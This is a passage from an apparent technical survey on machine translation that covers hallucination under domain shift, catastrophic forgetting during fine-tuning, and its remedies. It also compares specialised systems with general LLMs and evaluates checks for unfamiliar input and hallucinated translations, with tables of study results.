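| Wang and colleagues | None | 58.8 | 11.0 | 39% |
| | Progressive translation | 58.4 | 12.6 | 30% |

Each group trained its own baseline and used its own raters, so results can be compared reliably only within an experiment. Even then, chance could account for part of a difference as small as the drop from 35% to 29% that Müller and colleagues reported. In the progressive translation study, the two raters agreed only moderately on adequacy and less well on fluency.

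The methods with the best BLEU scores weren't always the best at preventing hallucination. Distillation raised BLEU more than reconstruction did, but it reduced hallucinations by only two percentage points, compared with six for reconstruction. Müller and colleagues found that distillation mainly made the output more fluent. It may even be harmful when the first system hallucinates, because the second is then trained on those hallucinations. Raunak and colleagues used an automatic detector to estimate that a clean TED corpus contained 41 suspicious pairs. The count rose to 120 when an ordinary system supplied the translations, and to 688 when the system had been trained on one kind of mismatched pair.

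For comparison with progressive translation, Wang and colleagues reimplemented two earlier methods that create extra training examples from the same corpus. These reduced hallucinations from 39% to 28% and 30% respectively. The second method also matched progressive translation's out-of-domain BLEU score and slightly improved the in-domain score. This makes it doubtful that the intermediate steps are what matters, since several quite different ways of making training less uniform seem to help by a similar amount.

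In Müller and colleagues' German–English tests, the best combination, reconstruction with subword regularisation, averaged 13.2 on the four out-of-domain test sets. Their control system, trained on all five domains, averaged 35.4, so the best method closed only about 6% of the gap. The gains were somewhat larger for Romansh, where training used only 100,000 sentence pairs. Reconstruction with reranking raised the score on blogs from 18.9 to 21.6.

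Such a limit is to be expected because all of these methods reuse medical text. Better training can make the decoder depend more on the German word "Ableugner", but it can't teach the decoder the English for a word that the corpus doesn't contain. At best, the system fails in a way that the reader can see. That is a safety benefit, which BLEU largely fails to measure, but it doesn't make the system useful for subtitles.

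### What broader data achieves

The all-domain system that scored 35.4 had training data from every domain in the test, so its score isn't a fair target for methods that have to work on unseen domains. The comparison shows how much such data helps when a developer can get it, but not how well a broadly trained system handles a domain missing from its training data.

Two results in Wang and colleagues' study are closer to that situation. They trained another German–English system on only 180,000 sentence pairs from TED talks, which cover many topics. It hallucinated on 11% of sentences from software, law and medical text. The medical system, trained on 600,000 pairs, hallucinated on 39% of its test sentences. Part of the difference may be because the medical system also had to translate the Koran and subtitles, but the results still suggest that the variety of a corpus matters more than its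 size.

They also trained systems on 200,000, 2 million and 20 million pairs of subtitles. Training on more subtitles improved translation in the other four domains, even without any text from them. The added benefit of progressive translation shrank from 4.3 BLEU points with the smallest corpus to 0.9 with the largest, where it also lowered the score on subtitles by 1.6 points. More ordinary data can evidently provide much of the benefit of progressive translation.

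Voita and colleagues' measurements suggest a possible mechanism. They trained systems on between 1 million and 30 million sentence pairs. With more data, the source sentence generally had a larger share of the influence on the output, and its influence was more concentrated on particular source words at each step. The training data was all general text, so the experiment doesn't show whether 30 million sentences from drug leaflets would have the same effect.

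Ranathunga, de Silva and colleagues (2026) tested the role of variety more directly in *EnSiTa*, using a new dataset. They trained separate systems on up to 25,000 sentence pairs from each of nine domains, translating between English, Sinhala and Tamil. Transformers trained from scratch on one domain tended to translate another worse the more the two domains' vocabularies differed (a correlation of −0.56). Wikipedia text was the best single source of training data for translating the other domains. The Bible and literature were the worst, which is a problem for the many languages whose only parallel text is scripture.

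The divergence between domains mattered much less for pretrained models. NLLB-200 averaged 47.0 on chrF++ across the nine domains before any fine-tuning. In all nine, after fine-tuning on only 1,000 pairs from the domain, it beat the Transformers trained on that domain's entire corpus. The corpora are small, so this doesn't show what would happen with a million pairs, but it is strong evidence against training a new system for a low-resource language from scratch.

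Adding data from other domains didn't always improve in-domain quality. Ranathunga and colleagues mixed 1,000 sentence pairs from each domain and language pair. The mixture generally helped domains with fewer than 5,000 sentence pairs of their own, but a domain with about 25,000 usually did better with just those than with a mixture twice as large. A developer who cares about only one kind of text may therefore still have a reason to train narrowly, even though the system will translate other kinds of text worse.

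### Reinforcement learning since 2025

Minimum-risk training has a modern relative in reinforcement learning, where a model also produces its own translations and training favours those with high scores. A common version samples several translations of a sentence and compares each one's reward, r, with the group:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\text{std}(\mathbf{r})+\varepsilon}$$

Training makes translations with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. The small constant ε keeps the fraction from becoming huge when all the rewards are nearly equal.

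Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026), in *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, applied this to NLLB-200. Their reward needs no human translation. Half of it measures how close the source and the translation are in meaning, which should discourage fluent but unfaithful output, and half comes from a quality estimation model. Scores improved in all 13 languages they tested, by between 0.1 chrF++ points (Arabic) and 5.0 (Traditional Chinese). Training on English news also improved results on a general test set. These scores measure overall quality, so they don't directly show that hallucinations became rarer.

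Several studies compare reinforcement learning with ordinary fine-tuning on human translations. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) found reinforcement learning consistently better for legal translation, and cites work on other tasks in which it also handled unfamiliar data better. The difference was starkest in *TAT-R1* (2025), which used the same training data for both methods, then tested the models on English to German, a language direction outside that data. The model with ordinary fine-tuning wrote almost everything in Chinese and its scores fell close to zero, while the model trained with reinforcement learning improved.

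This broadly supports Wang and Sennrich's idea that a system benefits from training on its own output, even if the benefit doesn't show in its in-domain score. It doesn't isolate the effect of exposure bias, because the reward also differs. The models had also already been trained broadly, and an unfamiliar language direction differs from an unfamiliar domain.

Reinforcement learning also needs varied data. *Omnilingual MT* reports that its first attempt used translation instructions that followed a few narrow templates, and the model improved on similar data but generalised poorly. The gains became stable and carried over to other text only after a switch to a much more diverse set of instructions.

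## What a broad model loses when it is specialised

Broad training data is the best protection against these failures, so a developer who needs a specialist system will usually fine-tune a model already trained on such data. The risk is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a model is fine-tuned on new data. Fine-tuning changes the same weights that earlier training set, and the usual objective rewards only better predictions on the new sentences, so it doesn't preserve the weights the model needs for other kinds of text.

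A system that has forgotten how to translate news can still be better in its new domain than one that never learned. In the English–German experiments of Saunders and colleagues, a system trained from scratch on software text scored only 1.6 BLEU on news. Another system scored 37.8 on news at first, but only 8.0 after they fine-tuned it on TED talks and then on the same software text. It scored 56.3 on software, though, against 39.6 for the system trained from scratch, so it must have kept much of what it had learned about the two languages.

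Forgetting is also easier to repair than a gap in the original training. The developer usually still has the original model, and including a little general text in fine-tuning can prevent most of the damage. But someone has to test the model on general text before and after fine-tuning to notice the problem, because the in-domain score normally rises even when general translation gets worse.

### Which words a model forgets

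Saunders and DeNeefe (2024), in *Domain adapted machine translation*, examined what a fine-tuned model forgets. They trained a German–English Transformer on 43.9 million general sentence pairs, then fine-tuned a separate copy on each of the five corpora from the earlier experiments. They fine-tuned every copy for 20,000 steps to provoke forgetting. A careful developer would probably stop sooner on a corpus as small as the Koran's 18,000 pairs, so the losses are likely to be higher than necessary.

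The original model scored 35.3 BLEU on general text, mostly news. Fine-tuning lowered this by between 4.7 points (law) and 22.3 points (Koran). A lower BLEU score can mean worse translations or merely different wording, and it can also hide losses, because words that improve cancel out words that get worse. Saunders and DeNeefe therefore defined a measure that counts only losses. For a word w and a test sentence, let r be the number of times w occurs in the human translation, o the number in the original model's translation, and a the number in the fine-tuned model's. Then

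$$F(w)=\sum_{\text{sentences}}\max\big(\min(o,r)-\min(a,r),\,0\big)$$

Suppose the human translation contains "billion" twice, the original model also produced it twice, and the fine-tuned model produced it once. This sentence adds 1 to the total. If neither model produced the word, the sentence adds 0, since a model can't forget what it never got right. An improvement also adds 0, so it can't cancel a loss elsewhere. Adding up F for all words and dividing by the number of words in the human translations gives the share of forgotten words. (The researchers counted subword units, but the principle is the same.)

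The table gives this share for all words, then for words that never occur on the English side of the specialist corpus. The last column gives vocabulary coverage, which is the share of the general model's English subword units that occur at least once in the specialist corpus.

| Fine-tuned on | BLEU on general text | Forgotten, all words | Forgotten, words missing from the corpus | Vocabulary coverage |
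|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 30.6 (−4.7) | 7% | 27% | 59% |
| Software | 30.3 (−5.0) | 9% | 37% | 52% |
| Subtitles | 29.6 (−5.7) | 9% | 11% | 62% |
| Medical | 27.0 (−8.3) | 11% | 47% | 48% |
| Koran | 13.0 (−22.3) | 25% | 60% | 23% |

Not every forgotten word is a mistranslation. Saunders and DeNeefe aligned the two models' translations to see what had replaced the missing words. Some of the common replacements are listed below, with the number of times each word occurs in the specialist corpus.

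| Fine-tuned on | Forgotten word | Replacement | Effect on meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | billion (0) | million (464) | Wrong by a factor of a thousand |
| Koran | week (0) | month (35) | Wrong length of time |
| Koran | England (0) | Kingdom (10), in "United Kingdom" | Wrong country |
| Medical | game (0) | match (5) | Little or none |
| Subtitles | autumn (16) | fall (477) | None, but American |

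The changes of number and time are the worrying ones because they leave a fluent sentence with one wrong detail, which is easy to miss. The usual scores barely help to find them. Saunders and DeNeefe also adapted an English–Japanese model to three domains, and across all eight fine-tuned models the share of forgotten words had no significant correlation with the loss in BLEU or COMET.

Fine-tuning apparently makes some English words more probable just because they occur in the new corpus, and the model then uses them in place of words with similar meanings that don't occur there. The replacements don't come from bad examples in the specialist text. The medical corpus uses "match" only as a verb, in descriptions of experiments, and the only "web" in the Koran, the word that replaced "Internet", is a spider's web. In both cases, the German word in the corpus also differs from the one the model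 mistranslated. The model can still produce a missing word if the new corpus has no plausible substitute. "Genes" is also missing from the Koran, but the model fine-tuned on it still produced "genes" correctly, perhaps because the nearest available word was "species".

This explanation fits the vocabulary coverage figures. Across the eight models, lower coverage of the target language was associated with a larger COMET loss (the rank correlation had a magnitude of 0.9). The number of sentence pairs did not correlate significantly with the loss in either score. Size clearly has some effect, though. When the researchers cut the other four German–English corpora to roughly the size of the Koran, the BLEU losses rose to between 10.4 and 14.4 points, still far below the Koran's 22.3. Eight models are few for a correlation, but Saunders and DeNeefe also tested the idea directly by adding the missing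 words, as described below.

### Losses in ordinary fine-tuning

The thesis by Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami suggests that losses this large can occur even when researchers are not trying to cause them. It describes an English–German model fine-tuned on medical text with a common stopping rule, which ended training after ten checks in a row without improvement. The original model scored 33.9 BLEU on general text. The thesis compares seven combinations of subword units and vocabulary, and four of them show this kind of loss.

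| Source of subword units | Source of vocabulary | Medical text | General text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General corpus | General corpus | 53.6 | 13.1 |
| General corpus | Both | 53.4 | 15.1 |
| Medical corpus | Both | 53.1 | 7.0 |
| Medical corpus | Medical corpus | 54.8 | 7.7 |

Every setup lost at least 55% of its score on general text, and the worst lost 79%. The thesis recommends taking both the subword units and the vocabulary from the medical corpus if in-domain quality matters most. That looks like a poor choice for medical users who sometimes paste in other text. That setup scored only 1.2 points higher on medical text than the one that kept the general vocabulary, a difference that wasn't statistically significant in the thesis's own test, and it scored 5.4 points lower on general text.

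These losses are more than twice the 8.3 points that Saunders and DeNeefe measured for medical text. The reason is uncertain because the language direction and data differ. Longer training may have contributed, since runs in the thesis could last up to 200,000 steps.

### Large language models on one domain

*Salute the Classic* repeated the five-domain experiment with Llama 2, an open LLM from Meta. The 7-billion-parameter version, fine-tuned on law, scored 62.0 BLEU and 88.0 COMET on legal text, about 3 BLEU points and 5 COMET points more than a small translation model trained on the same corpus. The fine-tuned LLMs also beat the small models outside their domains, but their scores still fell sharply when the domain changed. On legal text, the LLM fine-tuned on the Koran scored 40.0 BLEU points and 14.4 COMET points below the one fine-tuned on law.

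Forgetting explains only part of this gap. The experiment compares two fine-tuned models, so the gap also includes what the law model gained from legal text, which the Koran model was not fine-tuned on. Saunders and DeNeefe's before-and-after scores are better evidence about forgetting.

The BLEU score fell by about 65%, but the COMET score fell by only 16%. Much of the BLEU loss is probably due to style, since legal translations follow fixed formulas and correct paraphrases score poorly on BLEU. In one example from the software domain, the human translation is "Method to calculate forecast" and the LLM fine-tuned on medical text wrote "Prediction method", which means nearly the same thing but shares only one word with the human version.

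The 16% drop in COMET understates how much meaning was lost, because even useless translations score well above zero. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026) used the same version of COMET to score a small LLM that could hardly translate Amharic. The model scored 45.6 COMET but only 0.2 BLEU. If 45.6 is roughly the floor, the Koran model's score fell about a third of the way from the law model's score to that of a useless translation. This is only a rough guide, because the languages and test texts differ.

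Some of the translation errors in *Salute the Classic* clearly change the meaning. One German sentence says that pipettes must stay in their intact foil packaging. The Koran model translated the packaging as "sterile packaging", and the software model as an "intact slide pack". The medical model translated "Tatort" (crime scene) as "the scene of the accident", presumably because accidents are common in medical text.

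A larger model reduced the need to specialise. The 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on all five domains scored 1.7 BLEU points below the Koran specialist on the Koran. At 13 billion parameters, the gap was 0.3 points, and the five-domain model beat the specialists in each of the other four domains.

### How much fine-tuning is too much

Fine-tuning an LLM on more parallel text can make its translations worse, even when the text is general. In *Salute the Classic*, the larger Llama 2 model translated general German text best after fine-tuning on 10,000 sentence pairs, scoring 43.6 BLEU. With 10 million pairs, it scored 40.0. The researchers suspect that a large amount of parallel text disrupts what the model learned in its original training.

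Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, found a similar pattern for forgotten languages. They fine-tuned models on a few languages and tested them on others. Fine-tuning on 117,000 sentence pairs mostly caused little forgetting, but with 54 million, small translation models fell close to zero BLEU on some languages. Because the two datasets also differed in quality, Liu and Niehues took samples of increasing size from the larger one, and forgetting grew with each increase. Larger models forgot less. Forgetting seems to depend on the amount of fine-tuning data relative to the size of the model.

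In the same experiments, low-rank adaptation (LoRA) caused about as much forgetting as ordinary fine-tuning, although many developers expect it to prevent forgetting. LoRA saves computing resources by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small set of additional ones, but the added weights still change what the model produces.

Some apparent forgetting turned out to be translation into the wrong language. Liu and Niehues fine-tuned Llama 3 on five languages, always paired with English, then tested it on translation between two of the five, such as German to Czech. Fine-tuning reduced the share of output in the right language from 85% to 22%. When the fine-tuning instructions were in the target language instead of English, the share was 82%, and translation quality was better than before fine-tuning.

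LLMs can also lose the ability to follow instructions about a translation, an ability most conventional systems never had. Scholz and colleagues fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on a million Spanish–English pairs. Its average COMET score rose slightly, from 86.0 to 87.0, but its combined score for following instructions about formality, grammatical gender and length fell from 71.1 to 32.3. A hospital that checked only the COMET score would see an improvement and miss this loss. For example, when asked for a formal Spanish translation, the original model used the polite "usted", but the fine-tuned model used the familiar form.

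### Mixing in general text

The simplest countermeasure is mixed fine-tuning, which adds general sentence pairs to the specialist corpus, commonly as many as there are specialist pairs. Saunders and DeNeefe compared this equal mix with Minimal Mix-in, a method based on their findings about vocabulary. It adds a general pair only if its translation contains a subword unit still missing from the fine-tuning data. For the medical corpus, it added 19,605 general pairs instead of 248,099.

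Each cell of the table gives the change in BLEU on general text, then the change on text from the specialist domain.

| Fine-tuned on | No general text | Equal amount of general text | Minimal Mix-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | −4.7 / +5.8 | −0.6 / +4.4 | −1.3 / +5.6 |
| Software | −5.0 / +8.2 | −0.5 / +6.5 | −1.1 / +7.9 |
| Subtitles | −5.7 / +3.6 | −0.8 / +2.7 | −3.0 / +3.4 |
| Medical | −8.3 / +6.2 | −0.7 / +3.4 | −1.7 / +4.7 |
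| Koran | −22.3 / +5.3 | −5.0 / +6.1 | −4.1 / +6.4 |

The small addition prevented most of the forgetting and kept more of the specialist gain than the equal mixture in all five domains. It also corrected the most alarming replacements. The medical model lost no correct uses of "billion", compared with 18 without the addition. This is good evidence that missing vocabulary causes much of the forgetting, but it can't be the only cause, since some forgetting remained. The method helped least with subtitles, whose corpus already contained almost every word in the general test set.

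Including general text when specialising a model reduces the specialist gain, most of all for medical text. The medical model gained 6.2 points with no general text but only 4.7 with Minimal Mix-in. A developer who is certain that users will only translate medical leaflets might reasonably leave the general text out, but users are rarely that predictable.

### Protecting the important weights

Mixed fine-tuning requires general training text, which the developer of a fine-tuned model may not have in large amounts. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) needs only a sample of it. The method estimates how much each weight matters for the old text, then penalises changes to the important ones. Saunders and colleagues minimise

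$$\text{loss on the new text}\;+\;\lambda\sum_{i}F_i\,\big(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}}\big)^2$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the penalty, θᵢ is the current value of weight i, and the value marked "old" is its value before fine-tuning. Fᵢ is the weight's Fisher information, which estimates how sharply the loss on the old domain would rise if the weight changed. λ sets the overall strength of the penalty.

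Suppose fine-tuning moves two weights by 0.1 each, and F is 50 for one and 0.5 for the other. With λ equal to 1, the penalties are 0.5 and 0.005. Training can therefore change the unimportant weight almost freely, but it will change the important one only if this improves the new translations a lot. L2 regularisation is a simpler version that sets F to 1 for every weight.

Saunders and colleagues tested both penalties on their Spanish–English system for health publications, which they fine-tuned on biology publications.

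| Training | BLEU on health | BLEU on biology |
|---|---|---|
| Health only | 35.9 | 33.1 |
| Health, then biology, no penalty | 30.3 | 36.6 |
| Health, then biology, L2 | 35.1 | 37.3 |
| Health, then biology, EWC | 35.2 | 37.8 |
| Both together from the start | 35.8 | 37.2 |

Without a penalty, the system lost 5.6 points on health, even though health and biology are closely related. EWC reduced the loss to 0.7 and also gave the best score on biology. L2 did nearly as well, so most of the benefit here came from having any penalty. EWC's importance estimates mattered more when an English–German system was trained on news, then talks, then software. Its final score on news was 8.0 without a penalty, 32.3 with L2 and 35.8 with EWC, while the software scores were almost equal.

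EWC is less reliable at preserving the extra abilities of an LLM. Scholz and colleagues compared eleven ways to reduce forgetting and then tested most of them on Llama 3.1. The table gives some results for Spanish. "General ability" is the average score on eight tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, coding and following instructions.

| Fine-tuning method | COMET | General ability | Instructions about translation |
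|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.0 | 66.8 | 71.1 |
| Ordinary | 87.0 | 55.8 | 32.3 |
| LoRA | 86.9 | 61.3 | 33.2 |
| EWC | 87.0 | 65.1 | 35.3 |
| Mixed, with examples of the instructions | 87.0 | 60.6 | 67.0 |
| Mixed, with the instructions worded differently | 87.0 | 60.9 | 33.7 |

EWC kept nearly all of the model's general ability but almost none of its control over formality and gender. Scholz and colleagues suggest that translation training hardly needs to change the weights used for mathematics and coding, but keeps changing those used for formality because formality is part of translation itself. They didn't measure how much individual weights changed, so this remains a hypothesis.

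Mixing in examples of the instructions worked much better, but the last row shows that the benefit disappeared when the training examples were worded differently from the test. The model had apparently learned to respond to particular prompts. A developer who relies on such instructions has to test them in the wording that users will write.

### Leaving the weights alone

The safest way to avoid forgetting is to leave the general model unchanged. One option is to run it alongside a specialist and combine their predictions at each word. Saunders and colleagues did this with weights that shift during the sentence, so that a biomedical model gets more weight once biomedical words appear. They tested the method on a mixture of news, talks and software text without domain labels. Three single-domain systems scored 26.8 BLEU when combined with equal weights and 38.8 with shifting weights. Sending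 each sentence to the system trained on its domain scored 36.4. The drawback of combining models is that several have to run at once.

With an LLM, the developer can put the specialist knowledge in the prompt instead. To translate a leaflet sentence about storing tablets, software searches older leaflets for similar sentences and gives them to the LLM with their human translations. Researchers call this in-context learning, although it doesn't change the model's weights, so without the examples the model works exactly as it did before.

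Giving the LLM unsuitable examples can make its translation worse. Pourmostafa Roshan Sharami's method tries different combinations and uses a quality estimation model trained for the domain to predict which will give the best translation. In tests with XGLM, a multilingual LLM, the method beat other ways of choosing examples as well as conventional fine-tuning.

A glossary is more compact than a set of examples, and systems have become good at using one. In *Findings of the WMT25 Terminology Translation Task*, Semenov, Huang and colleagues (2025) report on a contest in which systems used glossaries to translate software and financial text. They conclude that glossaries help most when the system is already good.

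*SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026) reports that a translation model with 7 billion parameters produced the required terms 94.2% of the time in the 2026 contest, only 2.2 points below the human translation. The developers hadn't adapted the model to the contest, though its ordinary training had included terminology exercises. On the previous year's test, it scored 94.0%, compared with 91.3% for a related model that they had trained for the task with reinforcement learning.

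These results look much better than the 37.1% that GPT-4.1 scored with a dictionary in its prompt, described earlier. The tasks differ, but GPT-4.1 had difficulty choosing among several listed translations. The organisers of the 2026 contest seem to have reached a similar view, since their paper is titled "The Hard Part is Finding the Terms, Not Using Them", according to the conference programme on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page.

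### Specialised systems against general LLMs

Whether specialisation is worth these risks depends on how much better the specialised system is, which varies with the language and the field. "Specialised" can mean that a system is built only for translation, like NLLB-200, or that it is also trained for one kind of text.

*OpenWHO* (Merx, Suominen and colleagues, 2025) compared translation systems with general LLMs on health text from the World Health Organization's professionally translated online courses. The courses were behind a login, so the models are unlikely to have seen them in training. The main test was a course on hand hygiene, translated from English into nine languages with little training data, such as Armenian, Somali and Sinhala.

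| Model | Nine low-resource languages, chrF++ |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 55.3 |
| NLLB-200 (54 billion parameters) | 50.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 49.4 |
| Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) | 48.0 |

Only Google's Gemini beat the translation system, and it did so when given the whole document. When the two translated one sentence at a time, their scores were within 1.5 points. A nurse who types a single instruction into a phone may therefore gain little from using Gemini. All four models scored similarly on French, Russian and Spanish.

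An automatic error analysis found that Gemini made fewer mistranslations and used fewer wrong terms, but left out more of the source and more often added details that weren't in it. Omissions are especially dangerous for patients who can't read the English, because they won't notice a missing warning. Merx and colleagues had no human ratings, and nobody has validated the neural metrics for these languages.

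The LLMs' lead is clearer on more general text. Dranch (2025), in *WMT 2025 Machine Translation Benchmark*, summarises the human ratings from the 2025 contest, which covered 16 languages. Gemini 2.5 won most often, and the conventional engines of Google Translate, DeepL and Yandex scored below the LLMs on every task. But none of the texts came from medicine or law, so the ratings are weak evidence of how the systems compare in specialist fields.

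The 2026 contest seems to have gone the same way. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a ranking with OpenAI's GPT 5.5 near the top and small open models near the bottom. Wayfinder and Lumen, two entries built for translation but not for one kind of text, were also near the top. An LLM produced this ranking without human translations to compare against, so it might favour the kind of text that LLMs write.

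Narrower specialisation still helps in some cases. GGLab's *Sigturk Shared Task Eacl26* (2026) reports on a contest to correct Turkish translations of scientific text using a glossary. A fine-tuned model with 4 billion parameters beat GPT-5.2, the organisers' best baseline, although all the models were still well behind human experts on terminology. The table lists this result with the other comparisons, including some from earlier sections.

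| Text and languages | Specialised system | General LLM | Better system | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health courses, nine low-resource languages | NLLB-200, not trained for health | Gemini 2.5 Flash | General LLM | Merx and colleagues |
| Health courses, French, Russian and Spanish | NLLB-200, not trained for health | Gemini 2.5 Flash | About equal | Merx and colleagues |
| Swiss law | Fine-tuned open LLMs | Strongest commercial models | General LLM | *SwiLTra-Bench* |
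| Scientific text, English–Turkish correction | Fine-tuned 4-billion-parameter model | GPT-5.2 | Specialised | GGLab |
| Live chat, Korean–English | Fine-tuned 1-billion-parameter model | GPT-5.1 | Depends on the score | Park and colleagues |
| Mixed text, German–Romansh | NLLB-200 fine-tuned on Romansh | Gemini 3 Pro | Specialised | Vamvas and colleagues |

Specialised systems do best where the general model lacks something specific, such as a glossary's preferred terms, current slang or enough Romansh text. For a major language with no special terminology to follow, these results give little reason to choose a specialised system on quality alone. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash are no longer the latest general models, and newer ones may have narrowed the remaining gaps.

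NLLB-200 had no special training in health, and Merx and colleagues leave fine-tuning on health text to future work, so their results lack the comparison that would be most useful to hospitals. The results don't show whether a system specialised in health would match Gemini on the courses, or how much worse it would become at translating everything else a patient might say.

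## Whether software or readers notice the failures

A hospital could tolerate a system that sometimes fails if software or a member of staff caught the failures before a patient read them. Catching a failure can mean recognising that the input is unlike the training text, that a particular translation is bad, or that an error is dangerous. A check that does one of these well may be useless for the other two. The table shows this with three invented cases for a system trained on drug leaflets.

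| Source and translation | Does the input resemble leaflets? | Does the translation look good? | Do the doses match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient's message, "I feel woozy", becomes "Store below 25 °C" | **No: alarm** | Yes, it is a familiar leaflet sentence | There are none to compare |
| "The tablets are round" becomes "The tablets are about" | Yes | **No: alarm** | There are none to compare |
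| "Take one tablet" becomes "Take ten tablets" | Yes | Yes, all but one word is right | **No: alarm** |

The third error could kill someone but is almost impossible to notice, whereas the second is obvious and harmless. Most research concerns the first two kinds of check, probably because an error's danger depends on how the reader will use the text, which can't be determined from the text alone.

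### Recognising unfamiliar input

The check that needs the least extra computation uses the probabilities that the decoder already computes. If the words of a translation have a low average probability, the software can withhold it. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, tested whether this check identifies out-of-domain text. They trained an English–French Transformer on data from the 2015 translation contest, then gave it the same five kinds of text as in the German–English experiments, plus comments from Reddit.

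They also tested a measure of distance. For each source sentence, they averaged the encoder's vectors into a single vector z. They summarised the vectors of 100,000 training sentences by their mean μ and covariance Σ, and did the same for 100,000 sentences of general web text (μ₀ and Σ₀). The score is

$$D(\mathbf{z})=(\mathbf{z}-\mu)^{T}\Sigma^{-1}(\mathbf{z}-\mu)-(\mathbf{z}-\mu_0)^{T}\Sigma_0^{-1}(\mathbf{z}-\mu_0)$$

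A positive score means that the sentence is closer to general web text than to the training text. Suppose the vectors had one dimension, with mean 0 and variance 1 for the training text, and mean 2 and variance 4 for the web text. A sentence at 3 would score 9 − 0.25 = 8.75 and be flagged. A sentence at 0.5 would score 0.25 − 0.56 = −0.31 and pass.

The table gives each check's AUROC, the chance that a random out-of-domain sentence gets a higher alarm score than a random in-domain one. A perfect check scores 1, and guessing scores 0.5. The COMET check uses the version that needs no reference translation.

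| Test text | Low probability | Low COMET score | Distance from training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Medical | 0.36 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Koran | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| Software | 0.34 | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Subtitles | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.97 |
| Reddit comments | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.94 |

On medical, software, legal and subtitle text, the probability check did worse than guessing, because the system usually gave translations of these texts higher probabilities than translations of in-domain text. The distance measure worked well on everything except the legal text. Ren and colleagues found that the legal text shared more of its vocabulary with the training data than any other test set did, which may explain why none of the checks flagged it as out-of-domain.

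Failing to flag the legal text as unfamiliar would have done little damage, because the system translated it better than the other out-of-domain texts. This illustrates why unfamiliar input and bad translation need separate checks. A hospital that blocked everything labeled "law" would lose some of the system's better translations.

Ren and colleagues therefore also tried to predict quality directly. They measured success with Kendall's tau, which is the share of translation pairs that a check ranks correctly minus the share it ranks in the wrong order. On a mixture of in-domain and out-of-domain text, probability alone had a tau of 0.29 and COMET 0.34. Adding a sentence's rank by probability to its rank by distance gave 0.36. This combination takes little compute, but it still puts about a third of pairs in the wrong order. The "correct" order also came from BLEURT, another trained metric,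 rather than from people.

### Disagreement between sampled translations

If a system has learned little about a kind of sentence, small changes inside the network may produce very different translations. Xiao, Gomez and Gal (2020), in *Wat zei je?*, used this as a warning sign. They translated each sentence several times, randomly switching off parts of the network each time, and compared every pair of results with BLEU (on a scale of 0 to 1). For N translations, their measure of disagreement is, apart from a constant factor,

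$$\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j\neq i}\big(1-\text{BLEU}(y_i,y_j)\big)^2$$

Two translations with a BLEU score of 0.9 against each other contribute 0.01, and two with a score of 0.1 contribute 0.81.

In one test, the researchers gave a German–English system 3,000 German sentences mixed with 3,000 Dutch ones. Dutch resembles German because the two languages share many word forms, but the system's translations of the Dutch were mostly meaningless. When the researchers kept only the half of the translations with the least disagreement, the BLEU score was nearly as high as for the German sentences alone. The system's probabilities separated the two languages much less well. Disagreement was also a better guide than probability when a system trained on news commentary translated European Parliament speeches.

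The method needs no human ratings, but sampling ten translations takes roughly ten times as much computing as producing one. It could also miss a hallucination that the system produces every time, which might happen with a narrow system that has few sentences to fall back on. The tests with Dutch and parliamentary speeches don't rule this out.

### Recognising a hallucination

Other checks compare the translation with its source. A multilingual encoder such as LASER maps sentences in many languages to vectors in one shared space, where a sentence and its translation should lie close together. Quality estimation models are trained on human ratings to predict which pairs of source and translation are good.

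Xu and colleagues compared several checks for hallucinations in out-of-domain translations. They had bilingual annotators identify the hallucinations among about 400 machine translations of EU law from German and about 400 of TED talks from English. The table gives each check's AUROC for distinguishing hallucinations from other output, including other bad translations.

| Check | What it needs | EU law, German–English | TED talks, English–Chinese |
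|---|---|---|---|
| System's own probability | The decoder's probabilities | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| Similarity in LASER's shared space | An encoder for both languages | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| COMET-QE | Human quality ratings | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| Classifier based on the language model XLM-R | About 300,000 artificial examples | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Patterns of source contribution | Access to the system's internals and about 1,000 artificial examples | 0.91 | 0.97 |

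The system's own probability for a translation was again no better than guessing at detecting hallucinations. Xu and colleagues found low probabilities for faithful translations with rare words and high probabilities for hallucinations made of common words. This fits Wang and Sennrich's finding that the later words of a sentence unrelated to the source can be as probable as those of a correct translation.

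The XLM-R classifier was excellent on the talks but caught only 21% of the hallucinations in the law texts. The researchers attribute this to domain shift, since EU law differs more from the classifier's training text than the talks do. A detector can therefore fail for the same reason as the translation system it checks. The contribution patterns held up much better, probably because they reflect how the decoder is working rather than what the text is about. But a hospital usually can't get them from a commercial translation service.

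A good AUROC also doesn't guarantee useful alarms, because somebody has to choose the score that triggers them. With a threshold chosen on artificial examples, COMET-QE caught 99% of the hallucinations in the talks, but two-thirds of its alarms were false. On the law texts, it caught 71%, and 28% of its alarms were false.

Hallucinations made up 27% of the talks test set and 45% of the law test set, far more than in normal use. Xu and colleagues therefore also translated 10,000 ordinary news sentences and examined the 20 translations that each of the three strongest detectors rated most suspicious. Only 35% to 45% were hallucinations. When they flagged a translation only if the contribution patterns and LASER agreed, they flagged nine, of which apparently eight were hallucinations. But nobody read the other translations to see how many hallucinations the two detectors had missed.

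Detecting a bad translation is most useful if a better one can replace it. Guerreiro and colleagues tried passing sentences with hallucinated translations to a second system. This often failed when the second system had the same design and training data as the first, but worked much better when it was quite different. A hospital that wants a backup for a narrow system should therefore probably not train the backup on the same leaflets.

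### Alarms that nobody has checked

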